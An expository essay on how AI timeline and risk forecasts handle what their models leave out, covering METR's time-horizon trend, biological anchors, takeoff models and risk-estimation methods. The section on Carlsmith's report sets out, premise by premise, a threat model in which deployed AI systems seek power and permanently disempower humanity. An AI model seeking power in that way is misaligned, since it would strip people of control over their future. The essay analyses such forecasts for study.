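# How AI risk and timeline forecasts should handle developments their models cannot represent

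## Kinds of error a forecast's stated range does not cover

Quantitative AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause some harm. Most of the influential ones come from models, which are sets of equations that turn measured trends and guessed quantities into dates and probabilities. No model contains everything that could matter. A war could cut off the supply of chips, a government could order a halt, researchers could find a much better way to train AI systems, or the equations could contain a mistake. How a forecaster should handle these possibilities depends on how much the forecast's stated range already covers.

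Take a forecast from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a suite of 170 tasks and ran AI systems on the same suite. For each system they computed a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that line, they expected AI to reach one month of human work (167 working hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction puts the later end at mid-2031.)

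A range like this summarises a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the possible arrival dates. The median is the date with half the probability on either side. An 80% range usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving 10% of the probability beyond each end. Modellers can seldom work out such a distribution with algebra, so they use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter (a number the model needs, such as a growth rate), runs the model with those values, records the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the dates gives the percentiles.

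Kwa and colleagues used a variant. For each source of noise, they altered their data 10,000 times, for instance by resampling the tasks or multiplying the human times by random errors, and each time refitted the line and read off the date again. The resulting two-year range is a good estimate of how far noisy measurements could have thrown off the date if progress is exponential and stays that way. In the caption to their chart, they warn that the range leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they write "are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

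### Four sources of error

*Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on climate policy, separates uncertainty within a model, uncertainty across models, and uncertainty about whether any of the models is adequate. *Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) also separates unknown parameter values from the choice of model. Together, the two schemes give four sources of error.

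Even when a forecaster has the model and its inputs right, the outcome still depends partly on chance. A company may release its next system in March or June, and the same system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest.

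Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a quantity the model does contain. METR's estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240, and the effect on the date is easy to work out. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A month of work is 10,020 minutes, some 91 times as long, which takes about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, one-month AI arrives at the end of 2028. At 166 days it arrives in spring 2028, and at 240 days in summer 2029. (These dates run a little earlier than METR's own because o3 sat above the fitted line.)

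Model uncertainty means not knowing which of several written-down models is right. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading systems. The S-curve passes closer to the points, though it has an extra parameter and the two fits minimise different quantities. It puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Systems released around then had horizons near two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR declines to fit such curves because their left side looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

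Later evidence has favored METR's forecast. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). But Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. That point still holds, because two curves can both pass near the same 15 points and give completely different forecasts for the next three years.

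Misspecification means that none of the models written down is right. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. (Precisely, the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of human time.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the line bend. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. No slope or intercept in the straight-line model could have produced that flat stretch, so the error bars on METR's well-known chart don't cover this error. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth over calendar time. Once they had written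 down the bent curve, the choice between it and the straight line became ordinary model uncertainty.

Forecasters who fear overconfidence often widen their parameter ranges, but this addresses only parameter uncertainty. Suppose METR's doubling time could be anything from 100 to 400 days. Counting from o3, one-month AI would then arrive between January 2027 and June 2032. That range is wide, but growth is exponential and uninterrupted in every draw, so the probability that one-month AI never arrives is still zero. No draw levels off at four hours, or stalls for two years during a blockade and then resumes.

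A wide enough range may still happen to contain the true date, which is of some use. But if progress later stalls, a forecaster using this model will treat the stall as evidence of a long doubling time and push every later date back, even though progress may be about to resume at its old pace.

An 80% range should contain the outcome four times in five, but nobody can yet count how often AI forecasts fall short of this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check against and that influential models lack independent validation.

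### Three kinds of omission

How to respond to a misspecified model depends on what the model is missing and whether anyone could have identified the omission beforehand.

Forecasters sometimes leave out an event they know could happen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Everyone involved knew that a government might slow AI development down, but the group admitted in August 2026 that it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for this. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed they did not. The group has since resolved this by forecasting what happens if things go "as fast as is technically feasible".

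In other cases the model includes the right quantity but assumes a fixed relation that later changes. A lasting change in the process that generates the data is called a structural break, and it makes a model fitted to earlier data err systematically. METR's trend may have had a structural break. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for systems released since 2024 at about 3.5 months instead of seven, but allows that the change could be an artefact. At that pace, the 6.5 doublings from o3 to one-month AI would end in March 2027, more than a year before METR's 80% range begins. Kwa and colleagues had already reported that the 2024–2025 trend alone would put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had data on only seven leading systems and gave this result little confidence.

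Cotra, whose 2020 "biological anchors" report forecast AI from the computation needed to match a human brain, ran into the same problem. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate was very noisy (the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours), but Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. METR has since warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the task suite that produced the trend can't be used to determine when a system reaches 167 hours.

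A stated range also leaves out errors nobody has thought of, which can be identified only in hindsight. The clearest example in this field is a flaw in the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, which assumed that each further gain in software efficiency would be no harder to find than the last. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's replacement for that model, says "We didn't realize this implicit assumption". The old model also had a bug in how it filled in the years between the present and full automation of coding. Fixing these problems, along with other changes, moved the median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and the modelling changes had more effect than all the new data. *Calibration, Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Ecological Models*, a 2026 review, counts coding errors as part of structural uncertainty, alongside wrong assumptions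 about how the world works. That seems right for AI forecasts too, because either kind of error can make the forecast date just as wrong.

### A new training method: inside the model or outside it?

An out-of-model event is a development that no setting of a model's parameters can produce in its output. If a model does not include wars, a war over chip factories is clearly an out-of-model event. A new training method that gets the same results from a third of the computation is harder to classify.

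If a model forecasts a milestone from effective compute, it multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If, for illustration, computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A breakthrough that suddenly tripled efficiency would then bring the milestone forward by ln 3 / ln 12, or 0.44 of a year, which is a little over five months. If the milestone was four years away, steady efficiency growth of 4.1-fold a year instead of threefold would give the same date. Any sensible range for that growth rate probably includes 4.1, and so already covers the breakthrough's effect on the date.

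A year-by-year forecast that assumes steady growth can't include a sudden jump from a new method, whatever growth rate it uses. The method might also do more than save computation. If it lets AI systems keep learning after their release, as people do on the job, the old relationship between effective compute and ability may no longer hold, and no value of the efficiency parameter will correct for that.

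METR's trend has no efficiency parameter, but its slope already includes the effect of every training method that companies adopted between 2019 and 2025. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a small theorem. They multiply several S-curves, one for each technology, with inflection points spaced evenly in time. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection point. The rate falls each time a technology matures, and growth stops when the last one has matured. The version they fit to METR's data has two technologies, basic training and the newer training for step-by-step reasoning. It cannot represent a third, so the arrival of one would be an out-of-model event.

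The same discovery would fit METR's exponential trend, which Ge and colleagues point out can be read as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for new training methods therefore counts those breakthroughs twice, unless the new method is bigger than the ones in the record. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes that exception, arguing that most paths to full automation of AI research before 2028 would need "some reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough".

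Whether an event is out-of-model depends on the model and on the output in question. Forecasters can also revise a model to include events it previously left out. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has wondered whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. This would bring new paradigms into the model, but forecasters would have to guess how often they occur and how much they change the slope.

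### Omissions pull in both directions

Developments that a model leaves out can make its forecast too early or, as with Cotra's, too late. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, adjusted the output of a single model in both directions. Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. But Lifland also raised, from 43% to 60%, the chance of getting from there to superintelligence in under three years, largely because the model left out the automation of hardware research and production. Omissions that push in opposite directions still add uncertainty, and Kokotajlo kept the model's median but put more probability on both very early and very late dates.

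A development that a forecast omits may affect risk differently from how it affects the arrival date of powerful AI, so a forecaster has to assess the two separately. A legal halt would delay powerful AI and might give safety research time to catch up. A war over chip factories would also delay it, but would add dangers of its own and leave the countries involved less willing to cooperate.

Possible remedies include stating the conditions under which a forecast holds, reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that something unlisted is true, averaging several models, and adjusting a model's output by judgement. Others are using cautious decision rules when the situation is too ambiguous to trust a single probability, and watching for breaks so the forecast can be revised in time.

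## How compute-based timeline models work and what they leave out

Compute-based timeline models forecast the arrival of powerful AI from the amount of computation available to train it. The AI Futures Project traces the approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons and arrived at the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was far more detailed, and later models either borrow its structure or try to fix it. Its median date now looks about twenty years too late, even without any event outside the model.

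### The biological anchors calculation

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when that much would become affordable.

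The first part starts from the human brain. Scott Alexander retraced the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one floating-point operation, the basic arithmetic step in AI training. Cotra multiplied the total by ten because she expected AI systems to use computation less efficiently than brains do, so she assumed an equally capable AI would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second. At about ten operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network), it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020.

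Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Formulas that researchers have fitted to past training runs put the cost at about 10³⁰ operations multiplied by what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience, in seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. For a system that learns to finish sentences the answer comes almost at once, while for one that learns to run companies it might take years. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.)

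Cotra didn't know which horizon a transformative system would need, so she used three ranges. The middle one runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a little over 30,000 seconds, or about nine hours, which makes the requirement 3 × 10³⁴ operations. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the short range centres on about 10³² operations and the long one on about 10³⁷.

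Three other anchors reach a figure by different routes:

- The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes while its owner grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴. GPT-3's training had already used a tenth as much, so the figure looked far too low, and Cotra's median after adjustments was about 10²⁸.
- The evolution anchor counts what every animal with neurons has ever computed. Some 10²⁰ animals at a time, each performing 10⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, make 10⁴¹.
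- The genome anchor gives the AI only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but a very long horizon. The result is about 10³³.

Cotra gave the six anchors 90% of the probability, most of it to the three based on brain-sized neural networks. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low, and none for the possibility that they were all too high.

The second part of the calculation concerns growth. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Converted into yearly factors, these are about 1.3 for algorithms, 1.3 for prices and 1.4 for spending. Effective compute therefore grows about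 2.5-fold a year, and the wait follows from a short formula:

years to wait = log(R / E) / log(g)

Here R is the requirement, E is the effective compute of the largest run in the starting year, and g is the yearly growth factor. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. On Cotra's assumptions, by 2025 it would buy four times as many, and better algorithms would make each operation as effective as four in 2020. A $1 billion run would then have an effective compute of 1.6 × 10²⁷. The nine-hour horizon requires 19 million times as much. At 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching that level takes 18 or 19 years, until around 2044.

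Cotra did this for the whole distribution of requirements. The heavier anchors and the 10% reserve move the overall median later, to 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The model gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031 and 78% by 2100. Nearly all of that spread comes from R, because Cotra used a single forecast for each growth rate.

The formula also shows which errors matter. Because R appears inside a logarithm, a requirement that is ten times too high delays the forecast date by only about two and a half years. An error in g scales the entire wait up or down.

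### What later models changed

In Cotra's model, AI systems never help build their successors, however capable they become. Tom Davidson included such help in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). The end point of Davidson's model is AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's best guess, following Cotra, was that AGI would take 10³⁶ operations. Davidson also guessed that an earlier milestone, AI that can do 20% of those tasks (weighted by economic value), would need 10,000 times less effective compute.

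Between the two milestones, AI systems take over a growing share of the research on chips and software. Their work makes both more efficient, with diminishing returns, and the resulting gain in effective compute lets the next systems take over more of the research. Investors also spend more once they see that full automation is approaching. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years at 2.5-fold growth a year. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median crossing time of 3.6 years in Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation, so feedback and extra spending cut the time to about a third. The median date for full automation was 2045, and Davidson's best-guess settings gave roughly 2040.

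This model treats every improvement in software as a multiplier on physical computation. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, says that in this framework AGI is developed by improving and scaling up the current approach to machine learning, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". The model also omits the delay between training a system and using it, which makes the feedback somewhat too fast.

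METR's extrapolation does not use computation. Kwa and colleagues related the time horizon to the calendar date, so they did not have to estimate how much computation is equivalent to a brain, but their trend also leaves out the causes of progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's explanation of the model it released that December, lists several things that could change the trend. It would slow if companies ran short of chips, energy, money or recruits, and steepen if AI systems sped up AI research. The group also points out that if AI one day outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so on this view the trend has to steepen at some point even if nothing else changes.

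The AI Futures Model combines the two approaches. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how quickly the leading company will reach that amount. In the simulation, software improves through experiments, which require coding, compute and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). AI gradually takes over the coding and later the choice of experiments.

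Progress after that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and how quickly AI research taste improves, which makes the search more productive. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. If it doesn't, progress tapers off until more compute becomes available. Both outcomes occur in the simulations, so the model can represent this kind of abrupt acceleration, which would be an out-of-model event for METR's straight line.

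The group revised the model in August 2026, mainly because the requirement was hard to set using time horizons. It's unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The revised model adds two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

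A simplified version of the uplift method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift is now twofold, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be late 2027.

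The August revision also accounted for training time, which the December version had left out. When AI researchers find a better algorithm, they have to train a new system before they benefit from it. Including this delay made the fastest takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters suspects there are other omissions of this sort that the group hasn't thought of.

| Model | What can vary | What stays fixed | What can never appear in its output |
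|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | The computation that transformative AI requires | The forecasts for algorithms, prices and spending; the rule that enough computation is sufficient | AI speeding up AI research; a halt; a method that breaks the link between training computation and ability |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The requirement; the gap between partial and full automation; returns to research; investment | The current approach to machine learning; instant use of new systems | A political delay; a new paradigm |
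| METR's extrapolation (2025) | The slope and level of the trend | Exponential growth with calendar time; the horizon that counts as the milestone | A lasting slowdown or acceleration from any cause |
| AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026) | The requirement for an Automated Coder; growth of inputs, including (since August 2026) policies that cut the computation available; research taste; how fast ideas get harder to find | Data improving in step with algorithms; no automation of hardware research | A sudden jump from a new method; AI-designed chips shortening the takeoff |

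Over six years, forecasters moved the automation of research from the last column of this table to the second, but they have not moved new paradigms. Cotra also left out events such as a legal halt. The revised AI Futures Model can simulate policies that slow development by reducing the available compute, but the AI Futures group's published dates assume no such slowdown.

### How biological anchors fared

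Nobody can score Cotra's median until transformative AI arrives or 2050 passes, but the inputs can be checked now. Alexander did this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Epoch's measurements, the physical computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

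Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth. This seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is also the measured figure for physical computation alone. Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.5, as shown above, and Crox gives the same number for Davidson's original settings. So effective compute grew more than four times as fast each year as the models assumed, a larger error than Alexander reports.

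In the nine-hour example, growth of 10.7-fold a year from the same starting point in 2025 brings the date forward from about 2044 to 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress brings it to about 2035. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the missing growth. Alexander finds that both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices, so most of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which neither model treated as a separate factor.

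When posting the draft, Cotra warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well", and wrote in the report that algorithmic progress had received the least time of any component. The estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The computation this took fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than they would on transformative AI.

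Later research suggested the opposite. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute, but work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

Crox also reran Davidson's model with newer figures and got full automation around 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates explain only part of this result, although Alexander attributes it to them. With those rates alone, the model gave late 2034. Crox's second change was to lower the compute requirement for full automation to 2 × 10³² operations, some 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards from their effective compute. The resulting estimate is much less certain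 than the growth rates, because the 2.5% is a judgement based on a few benchmarks and interviews.

Both corrections change quantities that were already in the model, so the main error did not come from an event outside it. Kokotajlo recalls that, at the time, he replaced each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess and got a median of about 2030. This reflects well on the model's structure, but it is also a reason for caution, because if reasonable people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same equations, the equations do little to determine the date.

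The error was large partly because Cotra entered algorithmic progress as a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to this before the new data came in and concluded that the model was overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist had separately noticed that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. With the growth rate fixed, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Cotra even thought it overstated the chance of early dates, because it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation.

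Replacing the single value with a range would have helped, though perhaps less than Hobbhahn's criticism suggests. Threefold progress a year halves the computation required every seven and a half months. Cotra's evidence gave longer halving times of 16 months for image recognition, 13 months for software that solves optimisation problems, and 13 to 36 months in an older survey of six fields. A range that fitted this evidence closely would have excluded the true value. To include it, Cotra would have had to doubt that old benchmarks were very informative about the frontier, and widen the range well beyond the data.

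Ordinary sensitivity checks could also miss the problem. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet at once. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made chip prices fall more slowly, capped spending at a tenth of Cotra's ceiling, and reweighted the anchors. The median moved only to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes "don't really do much". The slower hardware progress and lower spending had cancelled out the faster algorithms. Changing one input at a time, over a wide range, would have shown how much the median depended on algorithmic progress.

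By contrast, the anchors drew most of the ridicule but had little effect on the result. Alexander reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the extreme anchors cancel out. Cotra had named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, and it had the widest range in the model, but another input, set to a fixed number, caused more of the error.

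### New paradigms, and the case for bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, thought better inputs could not fix the method. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* argues that a change of paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. In a passage that Alexander's 2022 post quotes, Yudkowsky applies the model to the past. If algorithms have become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the older techniques should be able to match any achievement of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power, which he expected nobody to believe.

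The objection is that the model is misspecified. Multiplying computation by an efficiency factor works while researchers refine one family of methods, but not when a new method does things the old one could not do at any affordable scale, just as nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the technology of the day. Yudkowsky also concluded that powerful AI should arrive before Cotra's median, either because deep learning succeeds early or because something replaces it. He reasoned that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for a better one and would probably find it.

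The best-known defence of biological anchors is *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time and was answering sceptics in general. Karnofsky concedes that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model describes, that computation probably isn't the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the huge training runs unnecessary. As he understands it, climate modellers try to include every major factor and so arrive at a best guess, whereas biological anchors leaves out factors that are "almost certain to be significant".

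Karnofsky values it instead for limiting which probabilities are reasonable. By 2060, on Cotra's growth rates, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has proposed as necessary, and would have had forty years to deal with other obstacles. It would therefore be hard to defend a probability below 25%. The full set of bounds looks like this:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range Karnofsky could sympathise with |
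|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

In late 2026, Yudkowsky looks right that Cotra's timeline was too long but, so far, mostly wrong about why. Alexander judges that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened, and that the existing approach has produced results sooner than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky also gave few dates, so he deserves less credit for getting the direction right than a forecaster who had committed to a probability distribution.

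Alexander's verdict depends on how big a change has to be to count as a new paradigm. In 2024 AI companies began training systems to reason at length before answering, which made a system's ability depend on how much computation it uses while it works as well as how much went into its training. Cotra's model has no variable for the computation a system uses while it works. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter over the many orders of magnitude involved. He seems right as far as the twenty-year error is concerned, since faster growth accounts for so much of it.

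The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it has become harder to defend training compute as a single number that determines what a system can do. Its website now shows an index of benchmark scores by default, but the group still runs its simulations on effective compute. If the link between compute and capability weakens further, better estimates of compute growth will not fix the forecast, and Yudkowsky's objection will apply more strongly than it did to the original report.

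Karnofsky's lower bound of 10% for transformative AI by 2036 was sound, though some people at the time would have gone lower, but his upper bound of 50% now looks too low. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 if nobody slows development down. In that group's model, transformative AI usually follows an Automated Coder within a few years.

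Compute-based models are better at showing that transformative AI will probably arrive by a late date than at ruling out an early one. The case for arrival by a late date relies on computation becoming plentiful, so faster growth only strengthens it. The case against an early date relies on growth staying slow and on nobody finding a shortcut. Cotra's model fixed the growth rate and left out shortcuts, so it had little power to rule out early dates. Even its late bounds assume that developers are free to keep buying computation, which a legal halt or a war over chip factories would prevent.

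## What AI risk estimates leave out

A date for powerful AI doesn't show how dangerous it will be, so forecasters estimate the danger separately. They have no trend to extend, because humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, which would destroy its long-term potential through extinction or another irreversible loss. Instead, some forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps on one path to catastrophe, while others list hazards and add up their probabilities.

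### Multiplying along one path

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each one a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
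| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

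The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to a few premises can double a product like this. For example, raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% gives 10.6%.

Carlsmith's estimate covers what he calls "a very specific type of worry" and leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. A dictator could use obedient AI to take permanent control, or terrorists could use it to design a pathogen. If all these other paths together had a 5% chance, independent of Carlsmith's 5%, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

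The chain even omits some routes to the outcome it describes. If safe systems turn out to be only slightly harder to build than unsafe ones, the third premise is false, but a company in a hurry could still build an unsafe system that takes over. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this scenario because it multiplies the probabilities of all the premises being true.

In 2021 comments on the report, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, said he thought the stage probabilities were also too low. He objected that the report's format encourages what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky argues that people who split an event into many steps avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that are nearly certain, and fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had already happened.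 These errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If six probabilities are each a tenth too low, their product is little more than half the right answer.

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance at each and arrived at 2%. But a candidate who had cleared five of them would be a strong favourite to clear the sixth. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that the figure was an educated guess rather than the output of a statistical model.

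Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He made each premise explicitly conditional on the ones before it and included an appendix intended to prevent problems with multi-step arguments. The format can also produce high estimates. Reviewers who put their own probabilities on his premises got anything from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), so the structure did little to determine the result, as with Cotra's spreadsheet.

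Soares later argued, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% probability, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any step a probability near 100% will underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second, so listing the steps to survival instead doesn't avoid the fallacy.

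Some outcomes do depend on many uncertain steps, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps correctly gives a low number. The fallacy is still a good reason to check that number, for instance by estimating the same outcome in two or three larger steps, or by also breaking survival into steps and estimating its probability. If the results are badly inconsistent, at least some of the stage probabilities are wrong.

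### Adding up a list

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations consider many accidents at once. In probabilistic risk assessment, which they have used since the 1970s, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor core melted, and multiply the probabilities. Then they combine the results across the list. If the accidents are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one is

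1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, the chance of at least one accident is close to their sum. For three independent accidents with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, that chance is 5.9%, and the sum is 6%.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors go through a taxonomy of an AI system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it can act on in the outside world. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, and write down their assumptions. A tool combines the results into a report card. The taxonomy is meant to reduce omissions, since people who brainstorm without one tend to list hazards they have already heard about.

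*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, models nine kinds of cyberattack, each divided into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how much an AI with given benchmark scores would help the attackers, and the researchers combined these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting total is based on far more detail than a single guess, but it leaves out any kind of attack beyond those nine, however carefully the team modelled them.

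A risk estimate can also leave out the links between the items it covers. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle when it ignited the material sealing a cable passage. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Safety systems that looked separate depended on cables that ran together. Anyone who had multiplied the systems' failure probabilities would have concluded that they would almost never fail at the same time.

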